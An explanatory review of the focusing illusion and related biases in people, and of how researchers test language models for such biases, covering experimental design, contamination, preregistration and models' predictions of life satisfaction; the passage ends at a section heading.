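# Focusing Illusions and Related Biases in Language Models' Predictions

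## The focusing illusion in people and what it would mean in a model

The focusing illusion is the error of overrating a factor's effect on an outcome because one is paying attention to that factor. Someone considering a move to a sunnier city thinks about the sun, and so expects it to improve their life more than it will. The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman described the error in 1998. Their evidence concerned happiness, but they thought the error could affect any judgment of a whole made while attending to one part of it. The part that a question brings to mind is called the focal factor.

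People now ask language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, for forecasts of the same kind, such as whether a new job would be worth the move, how an election will go, or how long a piece of software will take to write. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up people's errors. It is hard to establish whether they have picked up the focusing illusion, partly because the evidence for it in people is more mixed than its fame suggests.

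### Happiness in California

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives. Others, chosen at random, rated the life of a student at another of the four universities who shared their values and interests. Everyone rated life overall and then eleven aspects of it, such as job prospects, social life and winter weather, on a scale from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied).

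The students who rated themselves were equally satisfied with life in both regions. After an adjustment for demographic differences, the Californians' lead in overall satisfaction was 0.01 points, although they were far happier with their winters (a lead of 4.03 points) and with their climate in general (2.35). The students who rated somebody else expected Californians to be more satisfied overall. Midwesterners predicted a Californian lead of 0.57 points, and Californians predicted 0.64.

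The students predicted satisfaction with the climate fairly well. Midwesterners expected a gap of 3.12 points and Californians expected 2.45, while the gap in the self-ratings was 2.35. The students went wrong when they used the climate to predict people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole.

Schkade and Kahneman explain this by a difference in what the two people attend to. A student in Los Angeles spends the day thinking about coursework, money and friends, while a student in Ohio who imagines that life thinks about what sets Los Angeles apart, mostly the weather. They found that students rated climate as more important to well-being when judging someone in the other region (3.28 on a five-point scale) than someone in their own (3.06). The predicted Californian advantage was also no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how satisfied the imagined student would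 be with the climate. The same happened with cultural opportunities, where students predicted a large Californian advantage but self-ratings showed almost none.

This evidence is decent but indirect. Schkade and Kahneman did try to shift attention directly, by telling half the students beforehand that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, but this made no difference to how important the students rated the climate. They took this as a sign that people don't think of the weather when they rate their lives, even after a mild hint. They may be right, but a stereotype that life in the Midwest is worse would produce much the same predictions, and they grant that some of their numbers may reflect one.

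Their paper ends with advice for the reader: "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." A footnote, quoted less often, adds that the problem is less severe when the thing in focus really is important.

### Moving attention on purpose

A more direct test changes where attention goes and leaves the rest alone. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, did this with the order of questions, in research with 360 undergraduates. They asked students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers had almost nothing to do with each other. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to .66, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. (Accounts differ on the lower figure. Schkade and Kahneman give .12, and a 2006 paper by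 Kahneman and colleagues, which Econlib quotes, gives −.012.)

The obvious interpretation is that the first question made the students think about dating, which then weighed heavily when they judged their lives. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack (1999) drew the broad conclusion from such results that people have no stable inner level of well-being to report, and form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

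Later evidence weakens that conclusion. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a 1991 experiment that was similar to the dating study but asked about satisfaction with one's relationship instead of dates. The original experiment had 100 participants and found correlations of .67 with the relationship question first and .32 with it second. The replication had 7,460 participants and found correlations of .38 and .44, a small difference in the opposite direction. At the sites where these questions came before any other task, the correlation was .41 in both orders, so earlier tasks in the session probably did not hide the effect.

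Other work also finds small effects, so the dating result probably greatly overestimates how much question order usually matters. Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a polemical blog post, reanalyzes a 2005 meta-analysis of question-order studies and estimates an average effect near zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* reports that topics raised during an interview have only small effects on how people rate their life satisfaction at the end.

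Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tried the opposite manipulation, drawing attention away from the focal event. Focalism is their term for thinking too much about one future event and too little about everything else that will happen around it. In their first study, 88 football fans at two Virginia universities predicted how happy they would be in the days after a game between their teams. About half of them first filled in a "diary" of a specific day shortly after the game, estimating the hours they would spend in class, with friends, at meals and so on. The diary group predicted milder feelings over the three days after the game and expected to think about the game less.

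When Wilson and colleagues asked fans about their happiness on the Mondays and Tuesdays after real games, fans were no happier after wins than after losses. Three of the 283 thoughts that fans listed on those days were about the game.

A third study followed the same people from forecast to outcome. Fans without the diary expected a win to put them 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but they ended up 0.14 below it. Fans with the diary expected a rise of 0.08 and ended up 0.54 below. The diary group's error was less than half as large, but the study had only 27 students, and the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = .10). Two further studies, on imagined national events such as a fatal accident in space, supported distraction as the mechanism, meaning that people moderate their forecasts because they realize other things will occupy their minds.

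The diary studies are small, but they are the best of these human experiments on attention because participants were randomly assigned to think about other activities or not, and the forecasts moved as the theory predicts. Without such a manipulation, an exaggerated forecast is much weaker evidence about its cause. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists other errors in predicting feelings, including projection bias, the habit of assuming that one's future tastes will resemble today's. Several of these errors can inflate a forecast even when attention plays no part.

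### Income and the weight ratio

One measure of the error is the weight ratio, which is the effect a forecaster predicts for a factor divided by the effect measured in data. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is correct, and a ratio of 3 means the forecaster predicts three times the measured effect.

In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) asked 2,775 online respondents how an unexpected 20% raise would change life satisfaction over the next year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents expected a gain of 5.2 points for an average person and 6.8 for themselves. In a large US survey, people with 20% more income are about 1 point more satisfied, and a long-run study of lottery winners implies a similar effect. With 1 point as the benchmark, the weight ratios are about 5 for others and 7 for oneself. Just before answering, respondents had read that marriage is associated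 with a gain of 4.6 points, so the average respondent expected more from the raise than from marriage.

Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião attribute this to people forgetting that they will get used to the money, rather than to attention. In their model, a permanent raise lifts satisfaction by (1 + θ)β at first and by β in the long run, where β is the lasting effect and θ measures the extra gain that fades. Someone who remembers how good the last raise felt at first and mistakes that for the lasting effect has a weight ratio of 1 + θ. For this mistake alone to produce a ratio of 5.2, θ would have to be at least 4.2, which means that four fifths of the initial gain would have to fade, and that is a lot to expect from adaptation. Their model also allows for beliefs that were too high from the start, which may well explain part of the ratio.

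The ratio may also be too high, because the question was about the next 12 months, while the benchmark describes a lasting effect. By the model's own logic, the first year should be better than the long run, so part of the gap may not be an error.

The beliefs respond to evidence. Respondents who read a summary of the research estimated the effect on themselves at 4.23 points, compared with 6.95 among those who did not, and about a third of the change remained a month later. They also became slightly less willing to trade longer hours for higher pay.

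The ratio of predicted to measured effect becomes meaningless when the measured effect is close to zero, so the difference between the two is a better measure in those cases. In the California study, for example, the measured effect was 0.01 points, so the predictions of 0.57 and 0.64 give ratios of 57 and 64.

### Anchoring, framing and the planning fallacy

Anchoring occurs when a number people have seen shifts their later estimate toward it. In the classic demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. The anchoring index, which divides the shift in estimates by the distance between the anchors, is 20/55 here, or 0.36. This differs from a focusing illusion, in which people give a real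 factor too much weight, because the wheel gave them no reason to think harder about any feature of Africa or the United Nations. Not every number people see has this effect. Klein and colleagues found that forecasts of a phone's sales were about the same whether it was named P17 or P97, although an earlier experiment had reported a difference.

A framing effect is a change in judgment when the same facts are described differently. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying one item for $15 and another for $125, with $5 off one of them at a branch 20 minutes away. When the discount was on the $15 item, 68% said they would make the trip, compared with 29% when it was on the $125 item. The two stories differ in which item is discounted, but the total bill and the saving are the same. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect with 7,228 people, at less than half the original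 size (49% against 32%). A frame can work by drawing attention to something, so framing effects overlap with focusing illusions. But a framing effect can be identified from inconsistent judgments of two descriptions, without knowing which judgment is right. Identifying a focusing illusion requires showing that a judgment gives a factor too much weight and that attention is the reason.

The planning fallacy is underestimating the time or cost of one's own task even though similar tasks have overrun. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honors theses when they would hand them in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best guess. The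 students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of .77 between predicted and actual times.

This is a fallacy and not just bad luck because people know their record. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said that about two thirds of their past projects had finished later than expected. They set this knowledge aside because they forecast from the inside view, which builds a prediction from the details of the current task, such as doing the analysis, then the write-up, then a week of corrections. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Those cases form the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate. When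 Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience to the current task, the optimism disappeared. Prompts for models later use the same idea.

Although Wilson and colleagues suggest a link between the planning fallacy and the focusing illusion, with the plan as the focal factor, the planning fallacy has three features that the focusing illusion lacks. It concerns the forecaster's own task, it errs in a known direction, and it requires a record that the forecaster ignores.

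Outsiders mostly avoid the error in the laboratory, where observers in the thesis researchers' last study overestimated how long other people would take, but results from real forecasting platforms look different. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 questions that people asked about their own futures ("Will I finish my draft by Friday?") on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for questions about outside events. In the first day of trading, other users pushed the prices of outside events down toward the base rate but barely did so for personal goals. Strangers who see only a person's goal, and no record of that person, apparently have trouble finding a reference class. A model that reads a user's plan often lacks that record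 too.

### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Software trains it on an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its guesses about the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in the style of the people who write that kind of document. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples of good replies and reward replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. A reasoning model is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that takes many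 steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results to the model.

Each stage could plausibly add to the error or reduce it, and only experiments can settle which. Pretraining text contains many cheerful remarks about life in California, and also the research that contradicts them. Post-training may favor answers that dwell on whatever the user brought up. A model that writes out its reasoning could list other parts of a person's life, as people did in Wilson's diary exercise, or elaborate on the factor it started with.

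When researchers adapt psychologists' experiments to language models, "attention" on a factor means that the prompt singles that factor out. Engineers use the word differently, for a component inside these models that combines information from different parts of the text.

### A wrong weight or a shifted weight

A forecaster shows evidence of a focusing illusion only if it gives a factor more weight when something draws attention to that factor. Giving a factor the wrong weight is not enough, though people easily confuse the two.

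Suppose a raise really adds 1 point to life satisfaction. A model predicts satisfaction from two descriptions of the same person, each a dozen lines long, that differ only in whether the income line includes the raise. If its predictions differ by 3 points, its weight ratio (the predicted effect divided by the real one) is 3. Now suppose the prompt asks a question about income before giving the same descriptions. If the predictions still differ by 3 points, the model overrates income but shows no focusing illusion. If they differ by 5, the extra 2 points come from attention. Emphasis can also make a prediction more accurate, as when it moves a model's ratio from 0.4 to 0.9, and "illusion" would be a poor name for that effect.

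The income survey shows only wrong weight. Every respondent answered a question about a raise, so we can't tell what they would have predicted while thinking about something else. If a model gave the same answers, it would be repeating a human mistake, quite possibly one learned from human text, and we would learn nothing about focusing.

The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that a weight is wrong requires a trustworthy measurement of the real effect, and for income even that measurement is debatable. A shift in the weight can be shown by comparing the two predicted effects directly, since the measured effect is the same in both ratios and cancels out. Better information about the factor would probably help with a mistaken belief, while a shifted weight probably calls for more thought about the other factors.

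If a model's prediction shifts when a prompt draws attention to a factor, the shift isn't necessarily a focusing illusion. Strack, Martin and Schwarz argued that people follow conversational norms when they use or ignore what an earlier question brought up. One of these norms is to assume that speakers mention things for a reason. A model's predictions can reflect the same assumption. If a user asks about moving to San Diego and brings up the weather three times, the user probably cares about the weather more than most people do, and a good forecaster should give it more weight. A fair test therefore has to draw attention to the factor without adding information about the person.

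## How a psychology experiment is run on a model, and how it can mislead

To test a model for a bias, researchers write two prompts that differ in one respect. The control prompt describes a situation and asks for a judgment. The treatment prompt adds something meant to distort that judgment, such as an irrelevant number. The researchers send each prompt in a separate conversation, so the same model can answer each version without having seen the other. Psychologists usually need two groups of people for this, because a person who has answered one version remembers it.

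Researchers also choose a temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable next word and gives nearly the same answer every time. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so researchers collect many for each prompt. They then turn the answers into a score and compare it with people's scores, either from earlier studies or from new participants who do the same task.

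Testing new participants is better than relying on the original results, because even people don't reproduce old results exactly. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares models with people on published experiments, repeated 15 of those experiments with 521 people. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. Without the new participants, we couldn't tell how much of the model's shortfall came from noise in the original data.

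### A battery of 30 biases

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, applied this procedure to 30 biases in 20 models. They started from a list of 188 biases and kept mostly those that the management literature mentions most often. For each bias they wrote a pair of templates with gaps, and GPT-4o filled the gaps to fit 200 scenarios about managers in different industries. Five versions of each combination of bias and scenario made 30,000 tests. They checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three.

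In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocates a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt adds the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model can reason freely before it picks an option, and a second call to the same model extracts the option from the answer. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests because models tend to favor certain positions in a list. They set the temperature to 0, so the variation in their data comes from the scenarios rather than from repeated answers. For comparison, they scored a program that picks options at random.

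The score for each test is

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the control and treatment prompts, y₁ and y₂ are reference points that depend on the test, and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. In most tests the reference points are 0, so the score simplifies to k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂). Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias.

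If a model rates a plan 6 out of 7 when the prompt gives its success rate and 3 when the prompt gives the matching failure rate, its framing score is (6 − 3)/6, or 0.5. A drop from 2 to 1 also scores 0.5, although it is only a third as large. The score measures relative change and is not an anchoring index, so the models' average anchoring score of 0.39 and the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment don't show that models and people anchor equally.

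The planning-fallacy test is harder to interpret. In the control prompt, the model estimates what percentage of the available time to allocate to a project. The treatment prompt also gives the percentage by which similar projects ran late. Malberg and colleagues count it as a planning fallacy if the model raises its estimate too little.

Suppose the model allocates 50% in the control version, and similar projects ran over by 20 points. If the formula subtracts the overrun from the second answer (y₁ = 0, y₂ = 20), a model that stays at 50% scores (50 − 30)/50, or 0.4, and a model that moves up to 70% scores 0. If both reference points are 0 and k = 1, staying at 50% scores 0 and moving up to 70% scores −0.29. The paper's description of the test doesn't give the reference points, so a score of 0 could mean either a full correction or no correction.

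On either reading, the test covers only part of the planning fallacy. Malberg and colleagues had no true completion times to compare the estimates with, so they tested whether a model uses a record given in the prompt. The test doesn't show whether the model would look for a record unprompted, or whether its estimates are too low to begin with.

| Bias | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model | Random choice |
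|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Anchoring | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Planning fallacy | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Nearly all the models shifted clearly in the framing and anchoring tests. The average for the planning fallacy was slightly negative, about what random choice would produce. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest framing score, but it is a very small model that failed to pick an option in a third of all the tests, so its score probably reflects confusion rather than good judgment.

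These scores are out of date, since all 20 models are from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) still uses the tests to study what happens to biases when models reason for longer.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to 220 scenarios written with psychologists and covering eight biases. In each scenario certain answers count as biased, and a model's score depends on how often it gives them. OpenAI's o4-mini gave biased answers least often (17.8%) and a very small Qwen model most often (57.3%).

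This method has no control prompt, so it can mistake other errors for biases. In one example, a person reads that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year and then estimates the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, but a weak model might give that answer without having seen any number. Larger models make fewer errors of most kinds, so this problem may explain why Knipper and colleagues found less bias in larger models, while Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between bias and a model's size or general ability.

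Models make many errors that people don't. In 2024, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reported that most of the models' wrong answers on its reasoning tasks were not the ones that human biases produce. GPT-3.5 made the typical human errors most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers.

### When the model knows the experiment

A model's training data may contain a test or its known result. This problem, called contamination, was already a concern in the first replications. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave an early OpenAI model 12 short scenarios, many of them from famous experiments. It answered six correctly and made the typical human mistake on the other six, but its answers stopped resembling people's when the wording changed slightly. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat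 costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs $0.10, but it costs $0.05. GPT-3 also answered $0.10, even when the puzzle was changed so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, avoided the famous items by using 150 new puzzles of this kind. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time, people 55%, ChatGPT-3.5 15% and ChatGPT-4 never. Because newer models answered so differently, a finding about "language models" could be out of date within months.

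Contamination can distort results in either direction, because a model that has read about an experiment may reproduce what the participants did or may give the answer presented as correct in textbooks. *CogGym* checked for recognition by having models without internet access try to name the source paper from the materials of 175 experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the exact title for 29 of them, and recognition did not seem to affect how well a model's answers fit the human data. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can know how framing experiments usually turn out without remembering any of their titles.

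Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built a set of experiments called PsyAgentBench to separate these possibilities. Each experiment has four main versions. The prompt either names the experiment ("a study on anchoring bias", for instance) or presents it as a routine task, and the content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as the price of a made-up commodity in place of a general-knowledge question. If an effect appears only in the named versions, the model may be acting out what it knows about the experiment. If it appears only with textbook content, the model may be recalling the published result.

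Bose tested each of these four versions with no persona, with a one-sentence description of an agreeable character, and with a one-sentence description of a skeptical character. Each combination used 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items, at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the results without a persona for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, next to the human figures that Bose took from earlier studies.

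| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants judge which line matches another in length after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. The score is the share of answers that follow the group. The model never followed the group unless the prompt named the experiment. When it conformed, it often stated the correct answer before giving the group's, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models from Meta almost never conformed without a persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

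Naming made almost no difference to anchoring, which depended on what the model had learned. The anchor had no effect when the model had learned the fact in question, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when the quantity was invented. Across the three personas, the anchoring index for invented quantities ranged from 0.90 to 1.01. People usually fall in between, because they tend to know something about the question but not the exact answer.

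The framing score is how often the model picks a safe option over a gamble when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains, minus how often it does so when the prompt describes them as losses. The model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The effect was larger with invented content, so the model was not simply reciting the published numbers. It may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and followed it.

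Malberg and colleagues found strong framing effects without naming an experiment, but the two results are compatible. Their test has the model evaluate something described by its success rate or its failure rate, while Bose's has it choose between a safe option and a gamble. In Bose's unnamed versions, the model picked the safe option almost every time under both descriptions, which would make a framing effect hard to detect. Bose's result is good evidence that naming an experiment can create an effect, but weaker evidence that the model is immune to framing in ordinary use.

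The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already put money into it. Bose found no sign of it under any condition, but the prompts stated outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the test easy to pass.

In a fifth experiment, the model divided points between members of its own group and outsiders. Without a persona, it refused in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the version. With either persona, it refused in less than 5%. These differences make the versions hard to compare, because each score covers only the answers the model gave. The skeptical persona also reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −0.32 with textbook content and −0.46 with invented content.

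Only the conformity experiment ran on more than one model, and the framing experiment used a single scenario for each type of content. The table describes gpt-oss-120B, and other models may well differ. But it does show that asking whether a model "has" a bias is too crude, because the same model can score 0 or 1 on anchoring depending on the question.

### One study run 2,430 ways

A researcher who tests a model for anchoring has to choose the model, the wording, the questions and the rules for discarding outliers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested every combination of nine models, three kinds of background instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 versions of the same experiment, and a researcher could reasonably have published any one of them alone.

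The anchoring indexes ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where they moved further than the anchor itself. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Depending on which versions they reported, researchers could conclude that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. They could also pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

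Vaccaro takes no position on whether models really anchor, and the range alone can't settle it. Some of the spread is probably real, since models differ and can answer some questions better than others. In Bose's experiment, that alone moved the index from 0 to 1. But a reader who sees only one version can't tell how typical it is. This also makes it less surprising that *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3, while later studies found plenty in other models.

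The language of a prompt and its level of detail can also change the results. In 2026, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gave the same tasks to three chatbots in English, Hebrew and Russian. In a task on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, only ChatGPT showed the human pattern, and only in Russian. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts raised the share of answers free of availability bias (judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind) from 72% to 87%. But they lowered the share free of overattribution (blaming people's behavior on their character when circumstances may explain it) from 67% to 52%.

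Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before collecting any data. The economist John Horton and colleagues have objected that this makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because researchers can easily try settings until one gives the result they hoped for. That seems right, but researchers could still do this search first and register afterward. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose pilot tests, which works only if they are honest. A more useful proposal in the same paper is to register a grid of models and prompts and report the results for all of it, which few psychology laboratories could afford to do with human participants.

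### Repeated answers are not a population

Researchers sometimes treat many answers from one model as if each came from a different person. In 2025, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reported querying each of two ChatGPT models 240 times to simulate 240 human subjects. Like people, the models preferred careful thought to intuition, and their average ratings were close to the human ones. The effects were unusually large, up to 4.77 standard deviations, with p-values as small as 10⁻¹³⁵.

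Effect sizes measured on a model are a poor guide to how strong its preference is. The standard effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. Suppose the averages differ by 1 point. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, d is 0.5. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same difference gives a d of 5. People's answers vary because people have different knowledge, tastes and histories, whereas a model's repeated answers to one prompt vary only because its words are chosen at random. A researcher could make d arbitrarily large by lowering the temperature, which reduces this randomness without changing the model.

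The p-value can mislead in a related way. Sampling one prompt more times gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer to it, but no information about other prompts or other models. Researchers need to test many different job decisions to support a claim about how a model handles them, and many models to support a claim about language models in general. Even then, the models are not independent subjects. Malberg and colleagues found that some models from the same family had similar biases, as one would expect if they share training data and methods.

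In some experiments, treating a model's repeated answers as if they came from different people can reverse the result. The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose had a model state a preference and estimate how many others would agree, then compared the estimate with the preferences in repeated samples from the same model. The samples were nearly unanimous, but the model estimated the modest majorities one would expect among people, so it seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Bose regards this as an artifact and recommends comparing the estimates with the preferences of an outside population.

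### When a mention is evidence

Even in a careful experiment, good judgment can look like bias, because mentioning something in a prompt can be a sign that it is relevant. Bose makes this point about anchoring. If a prompt is about an invented commodity and contains one number, that number is the only information the model has, and using it may be rational.

A standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates makes the argument more precise. Let x be the forecaster's own estimate, with variance V (a measure of its uncertainty), and let A be the anchor, treated as a hint with variance S. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is (1 − w)x + wA, where w = V/(V + S). When the anchor moves by one unit, the combined estimate moves by w, so w is the anchoring index. For a fact that the model can state reliably, V is close to 0, and so is w. For an invented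 quantity, V is very large and w is close to 1. Bose found almost exactly these values, so neither result is evidence of bias unless there is some reason to think the anchor was a poor hint.

Several items in the bias batteries have the same weakness. To test for availability bias, Malberg and colleagues had models estimate the probability of an outcome, with and without a recent example in the prompt. But a recent example is often evidence. A manager who learns that a supplier missed its last deadline should expect more delays. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples describes one person in overalls and boots and another in dress pants and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist and which is the electrician. Picking the person in dress pants as the therapist counts as bias, although electricians surely wear overalls more often than therapists do.

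One way to separate bias from sensible use of a hint is to ask questions about which the model has partial knowledge. Bose suggests this but has not yet tried it. Researchers could measure the model's typical error on such questions without an anchor, then check whether the anchor's pull grows with that error, as the formula predicts. They would still have to judge how reliable the hint is.

The other way is to control the reliability of the hint. If the prompt makes clear that the number came from a random draw, S is effectively infinite and w should be 0, so any remaining pull toward the number is an error. The original experiment used a wheel of fortune for this reason. The question about 87% in Malberg and colleagues' test doesn't present the number as random, so a model could reasonably take it as a sign of what the company has in mind.

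The same method can test for the focusing illusion. Suppose a model predicts a person's life satisfaction from a fixed description. In one condition, the user chooses to ask about the weather first. In the other, the prompt includes a statement that software picked the weather at random from a list of topics. The user's choice may justify giving the weather more weight, but after a random pick the weather should count for as much as it would if nobody had mentioned it. Any extra weight in the random condition is evidence of a focusing illusion. Repeating the test with each topic on the list would show whether the effect is general or specific to the weather.

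Announcing that a topic or number is random makes a prompt look like a psychology experiment, and Bose's results show that a model may behave differently when it identifies a prompt as one. A less conspicuous method is to give the model an unrelated task first, such as correcting the spelling in a paragraph about the weather, and then ask for the prediction. The model is then less likely to treat the topic as a hint, and nothing in the prompt resembles the famous experiments.

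## Predicting how satisfied people are with their lives

Nobody seems to have tested whether drawing a model's attention to one factor, such as income, makes it give that factor too much weight when predicting life satisfaction. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare models' predictions with what people say about their own lives. These studies measure how much weight a model gives to health, income and other factors, but they don't vary which factor the prompt emphasizes, so they can show that a weight is wrong but not whether a focusing illusion caused the error.

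### Predictions for 64,000 people

The main study is *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025). It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their circumstances and opinions. The researchers turned the answers of 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries into individual profiles of up to 46 items, such as age, education, health, income, religion and trust in the police. Four models predicted each person's life satisfaction from their profile: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

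The average error was 1.57 points for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, with Claude in between. For comparison, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a formula that adds up a fixed weight for each factor, to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 1.37 points, so Gemma's was 31% larger.

This comparison favors the regression, which was fitted to about 51,000 real answers to the same survey question, while the models were given none. People also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but the models were prompted for a number from 0 to 10. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), people's average answer was 7.01, Gemma's average prediction was 6.00, and the other three models' averages were between 6.93 and 7.34. Some of Gemma's extra error may therefore come from using the scale differently rather than from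 misjudging what matters in life.

All the methods did worst on people who were dissatisfied with their lives (4 or below). Any cautious forecaster would have this problem, because the safest guess about a stranger is near the average, but the problem was worse for the models than for the regression.

### The weight of each factor

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the weights by running the same regression on people's real answers and on each model's predictions. The regression estimates how much satisfaction differs between people who differ in one factor but match on the others. A model's weight ratio for a factor is the estimate from its predictions divided by the estimate from the real answers.

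| Factor | Link with satisfaction in the survey | Weight in the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Poor health | Lower satisfaction | Too high in all four |
| Unemployment | Lower satisfaction | Too high in all four |
| Education | Weak or absent | Too high in three (not Claude) |
| Income | Strong rise | Too low in all four |
| Perceived freedom | Strong rise | Too low in all four |

Perceived freedom is a person's own rating of how much choice and control they have. The models also gave too much weight to how important a person considers democracy, and too little to the country where the person lives. After adjustment for personal circumstances, a country's average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. For example, they missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico,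 Colombia and Peru.

The result for health resembles a known human error, in which healthy observers underestimate how happy disabled people are. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* attributes this error to focusing. The observers think about the disability, while disabled people consider their lives as a whole.

In *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that a model gave extraversion the wrong weight when simulating Chinese survey respondents. Extraverted people were happier than others in the human data but less happy in the simulated data.

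Some of the survey's weights may be poor measures of what improves people's lives. The question about freedom comes directly before the one about life satisfaction, and both use a ten-point scale. People who tend to give high ratings will do so on both, which strengthens the correlation between the answers. A model that gives freedom too little weight is therefore wrong about how people answer surveys, but not necessarily about how much freedom matters.

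### Why the income result is surprising

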